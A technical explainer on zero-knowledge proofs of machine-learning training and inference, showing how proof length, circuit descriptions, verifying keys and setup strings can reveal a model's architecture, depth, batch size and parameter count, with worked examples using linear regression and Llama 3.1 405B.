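# What zero-knowledge proofs of training reveal through proof size, circuit shape and public parameters

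## What a zero-knowledge proof of training hides and what it leaves public

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a claim is true without revealing the information that makes it true. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff defined the idea in the 1980s. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) gives the working example of privacy coins such as Zcash, where the payer proves that a transaction follows the currency's rules without showing the transaction to anyone else.

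A zero-knowledge proof of training applies the method to machine learning. A developer has trained a model, and an inspector, perhaps from a government agency, wants evidence about how the training went. The developer will not hand over the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or the training data, since both are valuable and the data may be private. Instead, the developer sends a proof, and the inspector checks it, ideally with far less computation than the training took.

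*Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, by Garg, Goel and colleagues, formulates the concept and suggests uses for it, such as by a lender accused of skipping fairness measures or a firm that must show it did not copy a competitor's model. The developer claims to have a model and a dataset that match two short published fingerprints, and to have trained the model on the dataset with a stated algorithm. The inspector checks this claim using the proof, the fingerprints and the specification of the algorithm, which includes the number of steps, the architecture, the learning rate and the batch size. A frontier developer may regard several of these details as trade secrets, but the proof does not hide them.

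### Statement, witness and circuit

Every claim of this kind has a public part, the statement, and a private part, the witness. The statement is everything about the claim that both parties know. The witness is the set of private values that make the statement true: weights, data and all the intermediate results of the computation. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses x for the public input, w for the witness and C for the computation that relates them. The developer proves that it knows a w for which C(x, w) = 0, meaning that every equation holds.

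C has to be written in finite-field arithmetic, which here means arithmetic on whole numbers that wrap round at a large prime, so the developer rewrites the training computation as additions and multiplications of such numbers. The result is a circuit made of equations called constraints, and the number of constraints measures its size. Scaling turns real-valued weights into whole numbers, so at a scale of 1,000, a weight of 0.731 becomes 731. Exponentials and similar functions take many constraints to write as arithmetic. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that provers therefore put the valid input–output pairs into a lookup table and prove only that every pair they used appears there. The scale and the tables are usually public. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the inspector rebuilds the tables independently, because a developer who chose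 the tables could change which functions the proof checks.

The circuit C is also public. In Peng and colleagues' definition, key generation takes C as input and produces a proving key and a verifying key, both of which are public parameters. Only the witness w stays secret, so a developer who wants to hide the model's shape has to encode that shape in w instead of C, which ordinary proofs of training do not do.

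The fingerprints are commitments, short values that each fix a larger piece of hidden data. A commitment should be binding, so that the developer cannot later present different data under it, and hiding, so that the inspector cannot recover the data from it. Without binding, a developer could use the same commitment for proofs about different models. Commitments also let separate proofs refer to the same object, so an inspector who has accepted a proof of training can later ask for a proof that a particular answer came from the committed model.

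A few messages are enough to check millions of equations because the check is made at a random point. Liang and colleagues treat each array of numbers as a table with 2ⁿ entries and turn the table into a polynomial in n variables. Different tables give different polynomials, which agree at a randomly chosen point with probability at most n divided by the size of the field. Their longest argument covers 2²³ entries, about 8.4 million, over a field of roughly 2²⁵⁵ elements, so a single comparison misses a discrepancy with probability below about 23/2²⁵⁵. Sumcheck, the protocol underlying most provers for large models, uses this principle to reduce a claim about a huge sum to a claim at one point. The developer then opens the commitment at that point, which proves the value of the committed table's polynomial there.

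### The simulator

The inspector plainly receives something, sometimes many megabytes of it, so "reveals nothing" needs a definition. Cryptographers use an imaginary program called the simulator. It receives the statement and never sees the witness. A proof system is zero-knowledge if an efficient program of this kind exists whose fake transcripts no efficient test can tell from real ones:

Sim(x) ≈ View(x, w) for every valid pair (x, w).

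Here, View is everything the inspector sees in a real exchange. The inspector could have run the simulator without the developer's help, so they could have learned from x alone anything they can learn from the real transcript.

A real proof is convincing even though a program called a simulator can fake one without the witness, because the simulator works under looser rules. It may fix the random challenge first and then write the earlier messages to fit, whereas a developer in a live exchange must send those messages before the challenge arrives.

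Definitions of zero knowledge differ in how they assume the inspector will behave. Liang and colleagues protect the witness against an inspector who follows the checking procedure correctly and then tries to extract more from the transcript. *ZKBoost* (2026), on proofs of training for the decision-tree method XGBoost, uses a definition that also covers an inspector who departs from the protocol. It guarantees that the proof leaks no information about the data or model "beyond the commitments".

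Neither version of the definition protects the statement x. The simulator receives x as input, so a proof can fully satisfy the definition even when x reveals the architecture, the batch size and the length of the training run.

The result that the developer proves can also reveal something about private data. In one audit that Liang and colleagues describe, the inspector picks a text and the developer proves the model's loss on it, which is low when the model predicts the text well. An unusually low loss is a common sign that the text was in the training data. Because the loss is part of the statement being proved, the inspector learns it even when the zero-knowledge proof is flawless.

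In a system that meets the definition, the simulator has only the statement x, and its transcripts must match real ones in length. The length of a proof therefore depends on the statement and the public parameters, not on the secret values of the witness. An inspector who measures a proof learns nothing that the full statement did not already fix, but may not have the full statement in readable form. A developer might hand over a verifying key and a proof without mentioning layers or batch sizes, and assume that these are secret. The definition does not guarantee this, because they are not in the witness.

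The definition of Garg and colleagues requires the number of training records to be public, but this is easy to miss because the definition doesn't mention it. Their simulator receives only the security parameter, a number that sets how hard the system is to break, which makes the guarantee look stronger than it is. The simulator can also use whatever the learning algorithm specifies, because the algorithm is public and fixed beforehand. The size of their proof for logistic regression grows in proportion to the number of training records and does not depend on the number of features per record. A simulator therefore could not produce a proof of the right length unless the number of records were among the fixed public facts.

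The definition of zero knowledge does not cover timing. The simulator has to match the messages in the transcript, but not how long they took to arrive.

### One step of linear regression

A small case shows where the line falls. Suppose a developer has n examples with d features each and fits a linear model by gradient descent, the method of repeatedly moving the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error. Write xᵢⱼ for feature j of example i, yᵢ for the correct answer and wⱼ for the current weights. With half the mean squared error as the loss and a learning rate η, one step is:

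1. Predictions: pᵢ = Σⱼ xᵢⱼ wⱼ, which takes n × d multiplications.
2. Errors: eᵢ = pᵢ − yᵢ.
3. Gradient: gⱼ = Σᵢ xᵢⱼ eᵢ, another n × d multiplications.
4. Update: w′ⱼ = wⱼ − (η/n) gⱼ, one equation for each of the d weights.

In a common way of writing circuits, each multiplication of two hidden values takes one constraint, and sums need no extra constraints because a constraint may contain a sum. The step then has 2nd + d constraints, or 40,020 with n = 1,000 examples and d = 20 features. A real circuit has more, since scaled numbers need rounding after each multiplication.

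| Quantity | Does the inspector know it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Number of examples n | Yes | It sets how many constraints there are |
| Number of features d | Yes | Same |
| Learning rate η | Yes, in the usual design | It is a constant in the update constraints |
| Numerical scale | Yes | Public parameter |
| Data xᵢⱼ and yᵢ | No, only a commitment | Witness |
| Weights before the step | Usually only a commitment | Witness; Garg and colleagues make the initial weights public |
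| Weights after the step | No, only a commitment | Witness |
| Predictions, errors, gradient | No | Witness |

Suppose the developer withholds n and d and discloses only that the circuit proves one regression step and has 40,020 constraints. The inspector has to solve d(2n + 1) = 40,020. Since 2n + 1 is odd, only 15 pairs of positive whole numbers fit. If the inspector also sees that the proof treats the weights as a table of 32 entries, and the system pads each table to the next power of two, as the one by Liang and colleagues does, then d lies between 17 and 32. The only pair left is 20 features and 1,000 examples. The inspector can work this out without breaking any cryptography, but still knows nothing about any individual weight.

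The developer can hide the learning rate η by making it part of the witness and writing the update as (η/n) × gⱼ = wⱼ − w′ⱼ. This still takes one multiplication per weight, so the number of update constraints stays at 40,020. However, the proof now shows only that some learning rate leads from the old weights to the new ones, and a rate of zero meets that condition whenever the weights have not changed. To rule that out, the developer has to prove that η lies in an agreed range, or commit to it in advance.

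So the developer has some choice about what goes into the witness, but hiding a value makes the claim vaguer or requires extra constraints. For a number like η, this drawback is small. The dimensions n and d are harder to hide because they determine how many equations there are, rather than appearing as values in them.

### Four claims that go by the same name

Developers and researchers use "proof of training" for claims that cover very different amounts of a training run. Much of what the inspector learns depends on which claim the developer makes.

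The most demanding claim to prove is that every training step was correct. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, a system that proves each iteration of gradient descent and combines the results through recursive proofs. A recursive proof shows that other proofs were checked and accepted, so one final proof can stand for the whole chain. The final proof's size and checking time don't depend on the number of iterations or the size of the dataset, so its length cannot reveal either number, though the developer may still state them openly. In *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) try to avoid proving the whole process by relying on how close the finished model is to an optimum.

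A second claim is that a single training step was computed correctly from committed weights and a committed batch of data. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) reports proving times per batch update, although its system can also combine several steps into one proof. Both parties agree beforehand on the network structure, the number of steps, the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into updates) and the learning rates. VeriLoRA, one of the provers that Xia and colleagues measured, proves one step of low-rank fine-tuning, in which a small add-on to the model changes while the large base model stays fixed. A single-step proof does not constrain what happened in the rest of the run. To cover the rest, the developer must supply a chain of such proofs, which the inspector can count unless the proofs are merged or the chain is padded.

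Liang and colleagues (October 2026) instead prove what value the finished model attains on a measure such as the loss. The inspector first fixes the measure, and the developer then commits to the circuit and the weights. The inspector chooses the test texts only after that, so the developer cannot tune the model to them. The circuit contains neither the optimizer nor the backward pass, which computes the gradients.

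The statement about the finished checkpoint contains the architecture, the measure, the test texts, the numerical scale and the lookup tables, but no step count, learning rate or dataset size. A developer who wants to hide the scale of a run therefore reveals much less by proving this statement than by proving one about the training. For the same reason, the inspector gets no evidence of how the developer produced the weights, so this kind of proof alone cannot show compliance with an agreement that limits the amount of training.

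In a sampled-step proof, the developer commits to the entire training run, the inspector draws some steps at random, and the developer proves only those. If 1 per cent of the steps are false and the inspector draws 300 independently, the chance of drawing no false step is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. A developer who falsified a single step out of a million would almost certainly escape detection, so the method suits claims where a developer would have to falsify many steps to gain anything. Sampling also makes the number of steps, or at least an upper bound on it, public, because the inspector needs that figure to draw steps at random.

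### Succinct is not the same as zero-knowledge

A proof is succinct if its size and the time needed to check it grow more slowly than the computation it covers. It is zero-knowledge if a simulator without access to the witness can produce proofs that look the same as real ones. Neither property implies the other. Garg and colleagues discuss an older family of proofs, MPC-in-the-head, that hides the witness but in its classical form is as long as the computation itself. Conversely, a very short proof can leak parts of the witness.

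Proofs labelled "zero-knowledge" do not always have that property. Allen and colleagues note that people in cryptocurrency circles often say "ZK" of proofs that are merely succinct. They trace the confusion to two widely used families, SNARKs and STARKs, whose members can be zero-knowledge but need not be. Their remark concerns proofs that blockchain transactions were processed validly, not any particular proof of training, but it is a reason not to rely on the label alone.

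What separates the two in practice is blinding, the random values that a prover mixes into its messages. Liang and colleagues document the gap in the basic form of the commitment scheme that they adopt, before they repair it. The scheme arranges a table of weights in rows and commits to each row m₁, …, mₖ as

C = m₁g₁ + … + mₖgₖ,

where the g's are public elements of a mathematical group and nobody knows how they relate to one another. This commitment is binding, but the same row always yields the same C. Anyone who guesses the row can compute its commitment and compare. If a row held a single weight stored in 8 bits, 256 attempts would find it. Nobody can search through all possible long rows, but an inspector with a specific suspicion has no need to. One who suspects that the developer started from a published model and left some layers untouched could commit to the published rows and look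 for matches.

Opening such a commitment also leaks information about the secret weights. In the unblinded version, the developer answers a query by sending a linear combination of all the rows in the clear. Each answer gives the inspector linear equations in the weights, and with enough independent answers the inspector could solve for them.

The repair adds one more public element, h, and a fresh random number ρ for each row:

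C = m₁g₁ + … + mₖgₖ + ρh.

Because ρ is uniformly random, C is too, whatever the row contains, so comparing guesses becomes useless. For the openings, the developer proves the requested value against a blinded commitment to it instead of sending the weighted sum. Liang and colleagues also mask the sumcheck messages, which requires one extra committed polynomial for each argument.

A developer assessing a system should look for these ingredients in its specification and check that the code includes them, because an unblinded proof also passes verification. Blinding does not change the number of rows, the number of rounds or the circuit. From here on, "proof" means a blinded proof, so anything the inspector infers must come from what is public by design.

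## What the inspector receives from each kind of proof system

Along with a developer's proof about a training run, the inspector needs the public inputs and a verifying key or some other description of the circuit. The public inputs are the values that the statement names, such as commitments and a claimed loss. Many systems also use a setup string, a long list of public numbers that both parties use to make and check commitments.

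How much each item reveals depends on the proof system as well as on the model. Cao, Cosby and colleagues (2026) compared the proving time and memory of six systems, including Groth16, Halo2, Winterfell and zkCNN, on a common set of small neural networks. The proofs an inspector would receive also differ in size. A Groth16 proof of any of those networks takes 128 bytes on a commonly used curve, while a Winterfell proof is typically hundreds of times longer.

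### Setup strings

Groth16 and many PLONK-type systems start from a secret random number τ. The setup string holds τ, τ², τ³ and so on, each encoded as an element of a mathematical group so that nobody can recover τ. Anyone who knew τ could forge proofs, so several participants usually generate the string together in a ceremony. τ stays unknown as long as at least one of them deletes their share of the secret.

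A universal string works for every circuit up to a maximum size. Public ceremonies have produced strings with 2²⁸ powers of τ, which support circuits of up to 268 million rows and take up 8.6 gigabytes at 32 bytes per element. Knowing that the developer used such a string gives an inspector only an upper bound on the circuit's size. The bound is much tighter if the developer publishes a shortened copy. Proving software often cuts the string to the smallest power of two that fits, so a file with 2²⁰ elements suggests a circuit of between 2¹⁹ and 2²⁰ rows. Checking a proof requires only a few elements of the string, so the developer can cite the full ceremony file and keep the short copy private.

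The upper bound applies to each proof, not to the whole model. The language model Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights and architecture Meta published in 2024, has 405 billion parameters. Running it on a single token (a word or piece of a word) takes roughly one multiplication per parameter. At one multiplication per row, it would fill about 1,509 tables of 2²⁸ rows. The developer would have to split the computation into pieces, which the inspector may be able to count, or use a proof system that does not write out every multiplication.

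Groth16 needs a further stage of setup that works the circuit's equations into the reference string. Whoever checks this stage needs the complete circuit. The developer cannot run it alone, because they would then know the secret values and could forge proofs. Either the inspector takes part and sees every constraint, or both sides trust a third party to do so and the inspector receives only the finished verifying key. This stage must be repeated whenever the circuit changes. If a training run changes its batch size twice and the circuit has the batch size built in, the developer needs three setups, and everyone who takes part in them learns that there were three.

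Other systems need no setup ceremony because they have no secret to protect. STARKs rely on a hash function, and some commitment schemes derive their public group elements by hashing a fixed text. The commitment can still reveal something about the model's size. In the row-by-row scheme that Liang and colleagues adopted, it contains one group element per row of the table. If a developer placed the 405 billion weights of Llama 3.1 in a single table of 2³⁹ entries, with 2¹⁹ rows of 2²⁰ entries each, the commitment would take about 16.8 megabytes. If a public layout rule makes the table as nearly square as possible, a table with 2¹⁹ rows has either 2³⁸ or 2³⁹ entries. The inspector can then work out, before any proof arrives, that the model has between about 137 and 550 billion weights.

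### Keys and proofs, family by family

A Groth16 circuit is a list of constraints, each requiring the product of two sums to equal a third sum. The proof consists of three group elements, however long the list is. The verifying key has a few fixed elements plus one for each public input, so an inspector who measures it learns the number of public inputs but nothing about the number of constraints. The proving key grows with the circuit, but the inspector does not need it to check proofs.

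This makes Groth16 attractive to a developer who wants to hide the size of a computation, but proving takes too long for direct use on large networks. The survey *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023) reports that proving VGG16, an image classifier with about 15 million parameters, would take more than a decade with plain Groth16. It reports an 18,000-fold improvement with vCNN, a scheme designed for this kind of network. Developers therefore tend to use Groth16 as a last step, to shorten a proof from another system.

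PLONK-type systems such as halo2 arrange the computation in a table with 2ᵏ rows. Some columns hold witness values, while the fixed columns hold constants, lookup tables and selectors (zeros and ones that switch a type of constraint on or off in each row). The verifying key contains the types of constraint, the value of k, one commitment per fixed column, and commitments that record which cells must hold equal values. These commitments have no blinding, so an inspector who guesses the circuit can recompute them to check the guess.

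The proof contains a commitment for each witness column, a few more for each lookup, and the columns' values at random points. With KZG, the usual commitment scheme for universal strings, the size of the proof doesn't depend on the number of rows. A longer proof therefore means more columns or lookups, not a longer computation. The original version of halo2 uses a different scheme that adds about 2k group elements, which would let the inspector work out k from the proof too.

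*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKS* (2024) shows how these pieces work together in ezkl, a toolkit built on halo2. The toolkit compiles a model into a proving key and a verifying key, which can be reused for any number of proofs. Each proof also includes a hash of the weights, so the inspector can confirm that two answers came from the same model. An inspector who receives the same verifying key in March and in June also learns that the circuit did not change in between, even if the hash of the weights did. The developer may not intend to reveal this.

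In layered sumcheck systems, the developer works backwards from the network's output to its input, using sumcheck at each layer to reduce a claim about that layer's values to a claim about the values of the layer before it. Both zkCNN and Kaizen, the recursive training prover of Abbaszadeh and colleagues, use this approach. The inspector has to know how the values in one layer feed into the next, so the circuit description typically lists each layer's operation and dimensions. The inspector can usually read this information directly, whereas other families of proof system encode it in commitments.

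A STARK records the computation as a trace, a table in which each row follows from the one before by fixed rules. The developer commits to the trace with hashes, and the inspector checks it at randomly chosen positions called queries. For each query, the proof contains one value per column and chains of hashes linking the answers to the commitments. The total length of these chains grows with the square of the logarithm of the trace length. With 50 queries, 100 columns of 8-byte values, 32-byte hashes and a trace that the developer has extended to 2²³ positions, a simple design produces a proof of about 480 kilobytes. Doubling the number of columns adds 40 kilobytes and doubling the length adds 38, so the inspector can't tell a wider trace from a longer one by proof size alone. The inspector seldom needs to infer the trace's width and length from proof size, because checking a STARK normally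 requires knowing both.

Folding schemes suit computations that repeat the same step, as training does. The developer combines the equations of each new step with a running summary of all the earlier ones, and produces a single proof at the end. In Nova, the best-known folding scheme, the final proof is the same length after ten steps as after ten million. The inspector still learns the number of steps, because the checking procedure takes it as an input, along with the first and last states.

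In a zkVM, the circuit describes a processor, and the model is a program that runs on it. The verifying key is therefore the same for every program. The inspector receives a program identifier, which is a hash of the compiled code, and any output the program makes public. The zkVM splits long runs into segments, each with a maximum number of processor cycles and its own proof. An inspector who receives these proofs separately can count them and estimate the length of the run. For efficiency, *Jolt Atlas* (Benno, Centelles and colleagues, 2026) applies the lookup-based method of a zkVM called Jolt directly to the tensor operations of a model in ONNX, an open file format for neural networks. Removing the processor ties the circuit more closely to the model, since a list of tensor operations is close to a description of the architecture.

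| Family | Setup string | Verifying key or circuit description | Public inputs | What proof length depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groth16 | Universal stage, then one specific to the circuit | A few fixed elements, plus one per public input | Commitments, claimed results | Nothing: always 3 group elements |
| PLONK-type, such as halo2 | Universal with KZG; bounds the number of rows | Row exponent k, constraint types, commitments to fixed columns | Commitments, claimed results | Columns and lookups; also k in the original halo2 |
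| Layered sumcheck | Varies with the commitment scheme | List of layers with operations and dimensions | Commitments, claimed results | Number of layers × logarithm of their width, plus openings |
| STARK | None, only a hash function and a number of queries | Trace width, trace length and the rules linking rows | Values at fixed places in the trace | Queries × (width + squared logarithm of length) |
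| Folding, such as Nova | Enough group elements for one step | Short description of one step's circuit | Number of steps, first and last state | Logarithm of one step's size, after a final compression |
| zkVM | Same for every program | Same for every program | Program identifier, program output | Number of segments, unless the developer merges them |

The table gives the usual form of each family. Systems for machine learning often mix them, for instance by running sumcheck on the matrix products and a lookup argument on everything else. A reviewer should therefore identify a system's components before applying any one row.

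### How much proof length can reveal

Layered sumcheck produces the most informative proof lengths. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has 126 layers and a width of 16,384, meaning that it represents each token by 16,384 numbers between layers. Each layer multiplies its input by seven weight matrices. To prove a matrix product, the developer runs sumcheck over the dimension that the two matrices share, which takes one round for each doubling of that dimension. In each round the developer sends a degree-two polynomial as three field elements of 32 bytes each, for a total of 96 bytes.

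Six of the seven matrices share a dimension of 16,384, or 2¹⁴, with their input. The last one, which ends the layer's feed-forward block, shares 53,248, and the system pads this to 65,536, or 2¹⁶. The totals are:

- rounds per layer: 6 × 14 + 16 = 100
- bytes per layer: 100 × 96 = 9,600
- bytes for 126 layers: 1,209,600

Suppose an inspector knows the proof format but not the model. Dividing by 96 gives 12,600 rounds. If the model has L layers, a width of at most 2ᵃ and a feed-forward width of at most 2ᵇ, then L × (6a + b) = 12,600. In most language models the feed-forward block is two to four times as wide as the rest, so b is a + 1 or a + 2. For widths from 1,025 to 65,536, only a = 14 and b = 16 give a whole number of layers, which is 126.

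The inspector has recovered the depth exactly, but the width could be anything from 8,193 to 16,384, because every value in that range takes 14 rounds. An extra layer adds 9,600 bytes, and doubling the depth doubles the proof's length. But doubling every width adds only seven rounds per layer, which lengthens the proof by 7 per cent.

A real proof is longer, since it also covers attention scores, normalization, lookups and the openings of commitments. The size of some of these parts depends on the length of the text, which is another unknown for the inspector. An inspector with access to the proving software can work without a formula by generating proofs for candidate architectures and looking for one of the right length. Random weights are enough for this, because the length of the proof does not depend on the weights.

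A proof of a training step also reveals the approximate batch size. For each weight matrix, the backward pass computes two more products. One passes the error back to the layer's input, and its sumcheck runs over the matrix's output dimension. For the seven matrices of Llama 3.1, this takes 14 + 10 + 10 + 14 + 16 + 16 + 14 = 94 rounds per layer. The other product gives the gradient for the weights, and its sumcheck runs over all the tokens in the batch. With a batch of 2²⁴ tokens, about 16.8 million, this takes 24 rounds for each matrix and 168 per layer. Including the forward pass, the complete step needs 362 rounds per layer, or about 4.4 megabytes for the model. Doubling the batch would add seven rounds per layer, just under 2 per cent. Proof lengths in this type of system are exact, so an inspector who knows the architecture can easily detect that difference and learn the batch size to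 within a factor of two.

The depth signal arises because the prover handles the layers one after another, and a different design can remove most of it. zkDL, the single-step prover of Sun and colleagues, treats the layers in parallel, which shortens proofs by a factor of the network's depth. In the example, the developer could commit to the values in all 126 layers, pad the number of layers to 128 and prove each type of matrix product once for the entire stack. Each type then takes seven extra rounds with four field elements per round. The proof of the forward pass shrinks from 1.2 megabytes to 15,872 bytes, before openings. Any depth from 65 to 128 gives the same length, so even if the developer chose this design for speed, the inspector would learn the depth only to within a factor of two instead of exactly.

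Suppose a developer proves each layer separately, and every proof has the same size regardless of the layer's width. The inspector can then find the model's depth by counting the proofs, but can't infer any layer's width from the proof length.

### Published proof sizes

Published figures cover very different claims, from one prediction by a small image classifier to a complete training history. The figures for the two largest models in the table are for proofs of inference, because nobody has published a proof of training at that scale. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a research prototype that proves a committed model produced a given response. Its measurements come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). The figures for Attestable, a company that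 announced its prover in August 2026, come from noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*.

| System | What the proof covers | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkCNN | One prediction by VGG16, 15 million parameters | 341 kB | 59.3 ms |
| zkDL | One training step of a 16-layer network | Under 20 kB | Not given here |
| Kaizen | All training iterations so far of VGG-11, 10 million parameters, batch size 16 | 1.63 MB | 130 ms |
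| Attestable | Inference with Gemma 4 31B on up to 16,000 tokens | 4.35 to 7.92 MiB | 157 to 648 ms |
| FlashProve | One 1,024-token request to Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | 18.78 MB | About 17 s on 24 threads |

Model size explains little of the variation in proof length. FlashProve's proof is about 55 times as long as zkCNN's, but its model has about 27,000 times as many parameters, and the proof covers a request of 1,024 tokens instead of one image. zkDL's proof is the shortest in the table, although it covers a training step, which takes more computation than a prediction by the same network. An inspector could infer almost nothing about a model from knowing only that its proof was 5 megabytes long.

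Even the same system can produce proofs of different sizes for the same network. One version of the zkCNN paper reports 230 kilobytes for VGG16 and a proving time of 163 seconds, and another reports 341 kilobytes and 88.3 seconds. The first version of the Kaizen paper gave 1.36 megabytes and 22 minutes per iteration, but Abbaszadeh and colleagues now report 1.63 megabytes and 15 minutes. In both cases the faster prover produces the longer proof. To interpret a proof's length, an inspector therefore has to know which version of the software made it, which developers often disclose readily.

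Kaizen's proof size does not grow with the number of training iterations, and the developer does not have to fix that number in advance. However, Abbaszadeh and colleagues do not claim that the size is independent of the model, and they measured 1.63 megabytes for one architecture and one batch size. Their prover also produces a new commitment and a new proof at the end of every iteration. The inspector can count the iterations if the developer forwards each commitment and proof as it appears, but not if the developer sends only the last ones.

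The Attestable figures are harder to use. noze reports that the company calls them alpha results, measured on a single H100 (a data-centre chip made by Nvidia) with either one sequence of 16,000 tokens or four of 4,000. The company converts the matrix multiplications to whole-number arithmetic. It had not named the proof system or published the field, the number of queries or a security analysis, and as of 12 August outsiders could not rerun the benchmarks. In November, Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) noted that the code was still unpublished. Because the proof system is unnamed, it is unclear which row of the inventory table applies. All the proofs concern the same model, but the longest is 1.8 times the size of the shortest, so something other than the architecture affects the length. The workload and the prover's settings are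 the obvious candidates.

With FlashProve, the inspector downloads a 6.5-megabyte commitment to the weights as well as a proof for each request. According to Help Net Security, the commitment takes about 39 minutes to prepare and covers roughly 16 million requests. Infobae explains that the provider must then repeat the preparation. If the provider issues a new commitment only when the old one runs out, outsiders can use it to estimate how many requests the model has served.

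### Compressing a proof to constant size

A developer can remove the signal in proof length with a recursive proof. The procedure has four steps:

1. The developer produces an ordinary proof, the inner proof, whose length depends on the model.
2. The developer writes the inspector's checking procedure as a circuit.
3. With the inner proof as the witness, the developer proves that this circuit accepts.
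4. The inspector receives only the outer proof.

If the outer system is Groth16, the inspector receives 128 bytes, whether the inner proof took 20 kilobytes or 20 megabytes.

The same technique can merge many proofs into one. The system in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) divides any component too large for a single proof into rows and then into segments of a fixed size. It proves each segment and merges the results step by step until one proof covers the whole inference. The design extends to DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, with constant proof size and checking time. Because the inspector receives only the merged proof, they can't estimate the model's size by counting the segment proofs.

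Kaizen merges proofs over time instead of across the model, so each iteration's proof also covers the proof before it. *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* points out that without this, proof size grows in proportion to the number of training rounds. A million steps at 20 kilobytes each would come to 20 gigabytes, and the inspector could divide by 20 kilobytes to find the number of steps. Recursion generally takes a lot of computation, but Abbaszadeh and colleagues report that their prover runs 24 times faster than generic recursive proofs and has 27 times less memory overhead. Tan and colleagues use an optimum-based claim, so the size of what they prove doesn't depend on the number of iterations, even though they don't recurse over the steps.

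The inspector can still see the verifying key after compression. The outer circuit contains the procedure for checking the inner proof, which depends on the inner circuit. In a layered sumcheck system, for example, a network with more layers has more rounds to check, so the outer circuit is larger and its key is different. The developer can write an outer circuit that accepts many inner keys and takes the actual key as an input. If that input is public, the inspector can still see which inner circuit the developer used. If it is private, the inspector knows only that the developer proved something about some circuit, and needs further evidence that the circuit was for training the model in question.

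Compressing a proof does not change its public inputs. If the proof is about a loss of 1.9 on a given text, the inspector still sees the loss and the text. A step count that was public in a folding scheme also stays public unless the developer rewrites the statement to leave it out.

Compression also doesn't hide how long the developer took to produce the proof. The developer must finish the inner proof before making the outer one, and the inner proof takes longer for a larger computation. FlashProve processes about 110 tokens per second on one H100, so a proof for 1,024 tokens takes a little over nine seconds, and shrinking the result to 128 bytes would add to that time. Infobae reports that FlashProve conceals the weights but not the architecture, and that Anthropic warns that someone who measures how long a proof takes might also learn something about the weights. The current version does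 not address this risk.

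## Reading the model architecture from the circuit

The developer usually discloses a model's architecture, so an inspector doesn't need to infer it. Liang and colleagues include the architecture among the public inputs, where it specifies the type of normalization, the way the model encodes word order, the type of attention and the activation function in the feed-forward block. These choices alone distinguish some well-known model families. For example, OPT uses LayerNorm and ReLU, whereas Llama, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-Coder use RMSNorm and SwiGLU.

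Provers for image models disclose just as much. *Architecture-private Zero-knowledge Proof of Neural Networks* (Guo, Guo et al., 2025) reports that existing schemes for convolutional networks reveal the entire architecture, including the number and order of layers, kernel sizes, strides and residual connections. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across an image, and the stride is how far it moves each time. On a 32 × 32 image, a 3 × 3 kernel with a stride of 1 produces 900 outputs and takes 8,100 multiplications. A stride of 2 produces 225 outputs and takes 2,025 multiplications. The stride also determines which pixels contribute to each output, so it changes the equations as well as their number. A residual connection adds a layer's input to the output of a later layer, and appears as an equation that links two distant parts of the circuit.

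Researchers who build these systems have mostly accepted the disclosure. Chen, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues (2024), in *ZKML*, present a compiler that turns TensorFlow models into halo2 circuits. The inspector needs the model configuration to check the proofs. They list this as a limitation, but think it matters little for many applications because many models, such as Llama variants, are open. Maheri, Haddadi and Davidson (2025), in *TeleSparse*, make the same assumption for the same reason. The argument works for a developer who uses a published architecture, but not for one who has spent money finding a better one. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, include the loss of architecture confidentiality among governance analysts' objections to zero-knowledge proofs of training.

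### From shapes to a parameter count

Suppose a developer strips the labels from the circuit description of Llama 3.1 405B, so that the inspector sees the operations and their dimensions but no names. The inspector can put the names back as follows:

1. **Width.** Each repeated block takes in 16,384 numbers per token and puts out 16,384, so this is the width.
2. **Feed-forward width.** Two matrices in each block expand the 16,384 numbers to 53,248, and a third brings them back.
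3. **Heads.** Attention compares tokens with one another in several separate groups, called heads. Each block has 128 such comparisons, on vectors of 128 numbers.
4. **Key-value heads.** The matrices that produce the keys and values, which the heads compare and combine, have only 1,024 outputs each. That is enough for 8 heads of 128 numbers, so 16 heads share each set of keys and values.
5. **Depth.** The same block appears 126 times.
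6. **Vocabulary.** The last matrix has 128,256 outputs, one for each token the model can produce.

To count the heads, the inspector needs the comparison step as well as the shapes of the weight matrices, since 1,024 outputs could also mean 16 heads of 64 numbers or 4 heads of 256. Liang and colleagues describe this step as a grid with one score per head for each pair of tokens. For a text of 512 tokens, each block of Llama 3.1 has 33,554,432 scores, and dividing by the 512² pairs gives 128 heads.

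The inspector can now add up the parameters:

| Part of the model | Shape | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Query matrix | 16,384 × 16,384 | 268,435,456 |
| Key matrix | 16,384 × 1,024 | 16,777,216 |
| Value matrix | 16,384 × 1,024 | 16,777,216 |
| Attention output matrix | 16,384 × 16,384 | 268,435,456 |
| Three feed-forward matrices | 16,384 × 53,248 each | 2,617,245,696 |
| Two normalization vectors | 16,384 each | 32,768 |
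| **One block** | | **3,187,703,808** |
| 126 blocks | | 401,650,679,808 |
| Input and output vocabulary tables | 128,256 × 16,384 each | 4,202,692,608 |
| Final normalization vector | 16,384 | 16,384 |
| **Whole model** | | **405,853,388,800** |

The result is about 406 billion, which agrees with the model's name. The inspector has obtained it without seeing a single weight.

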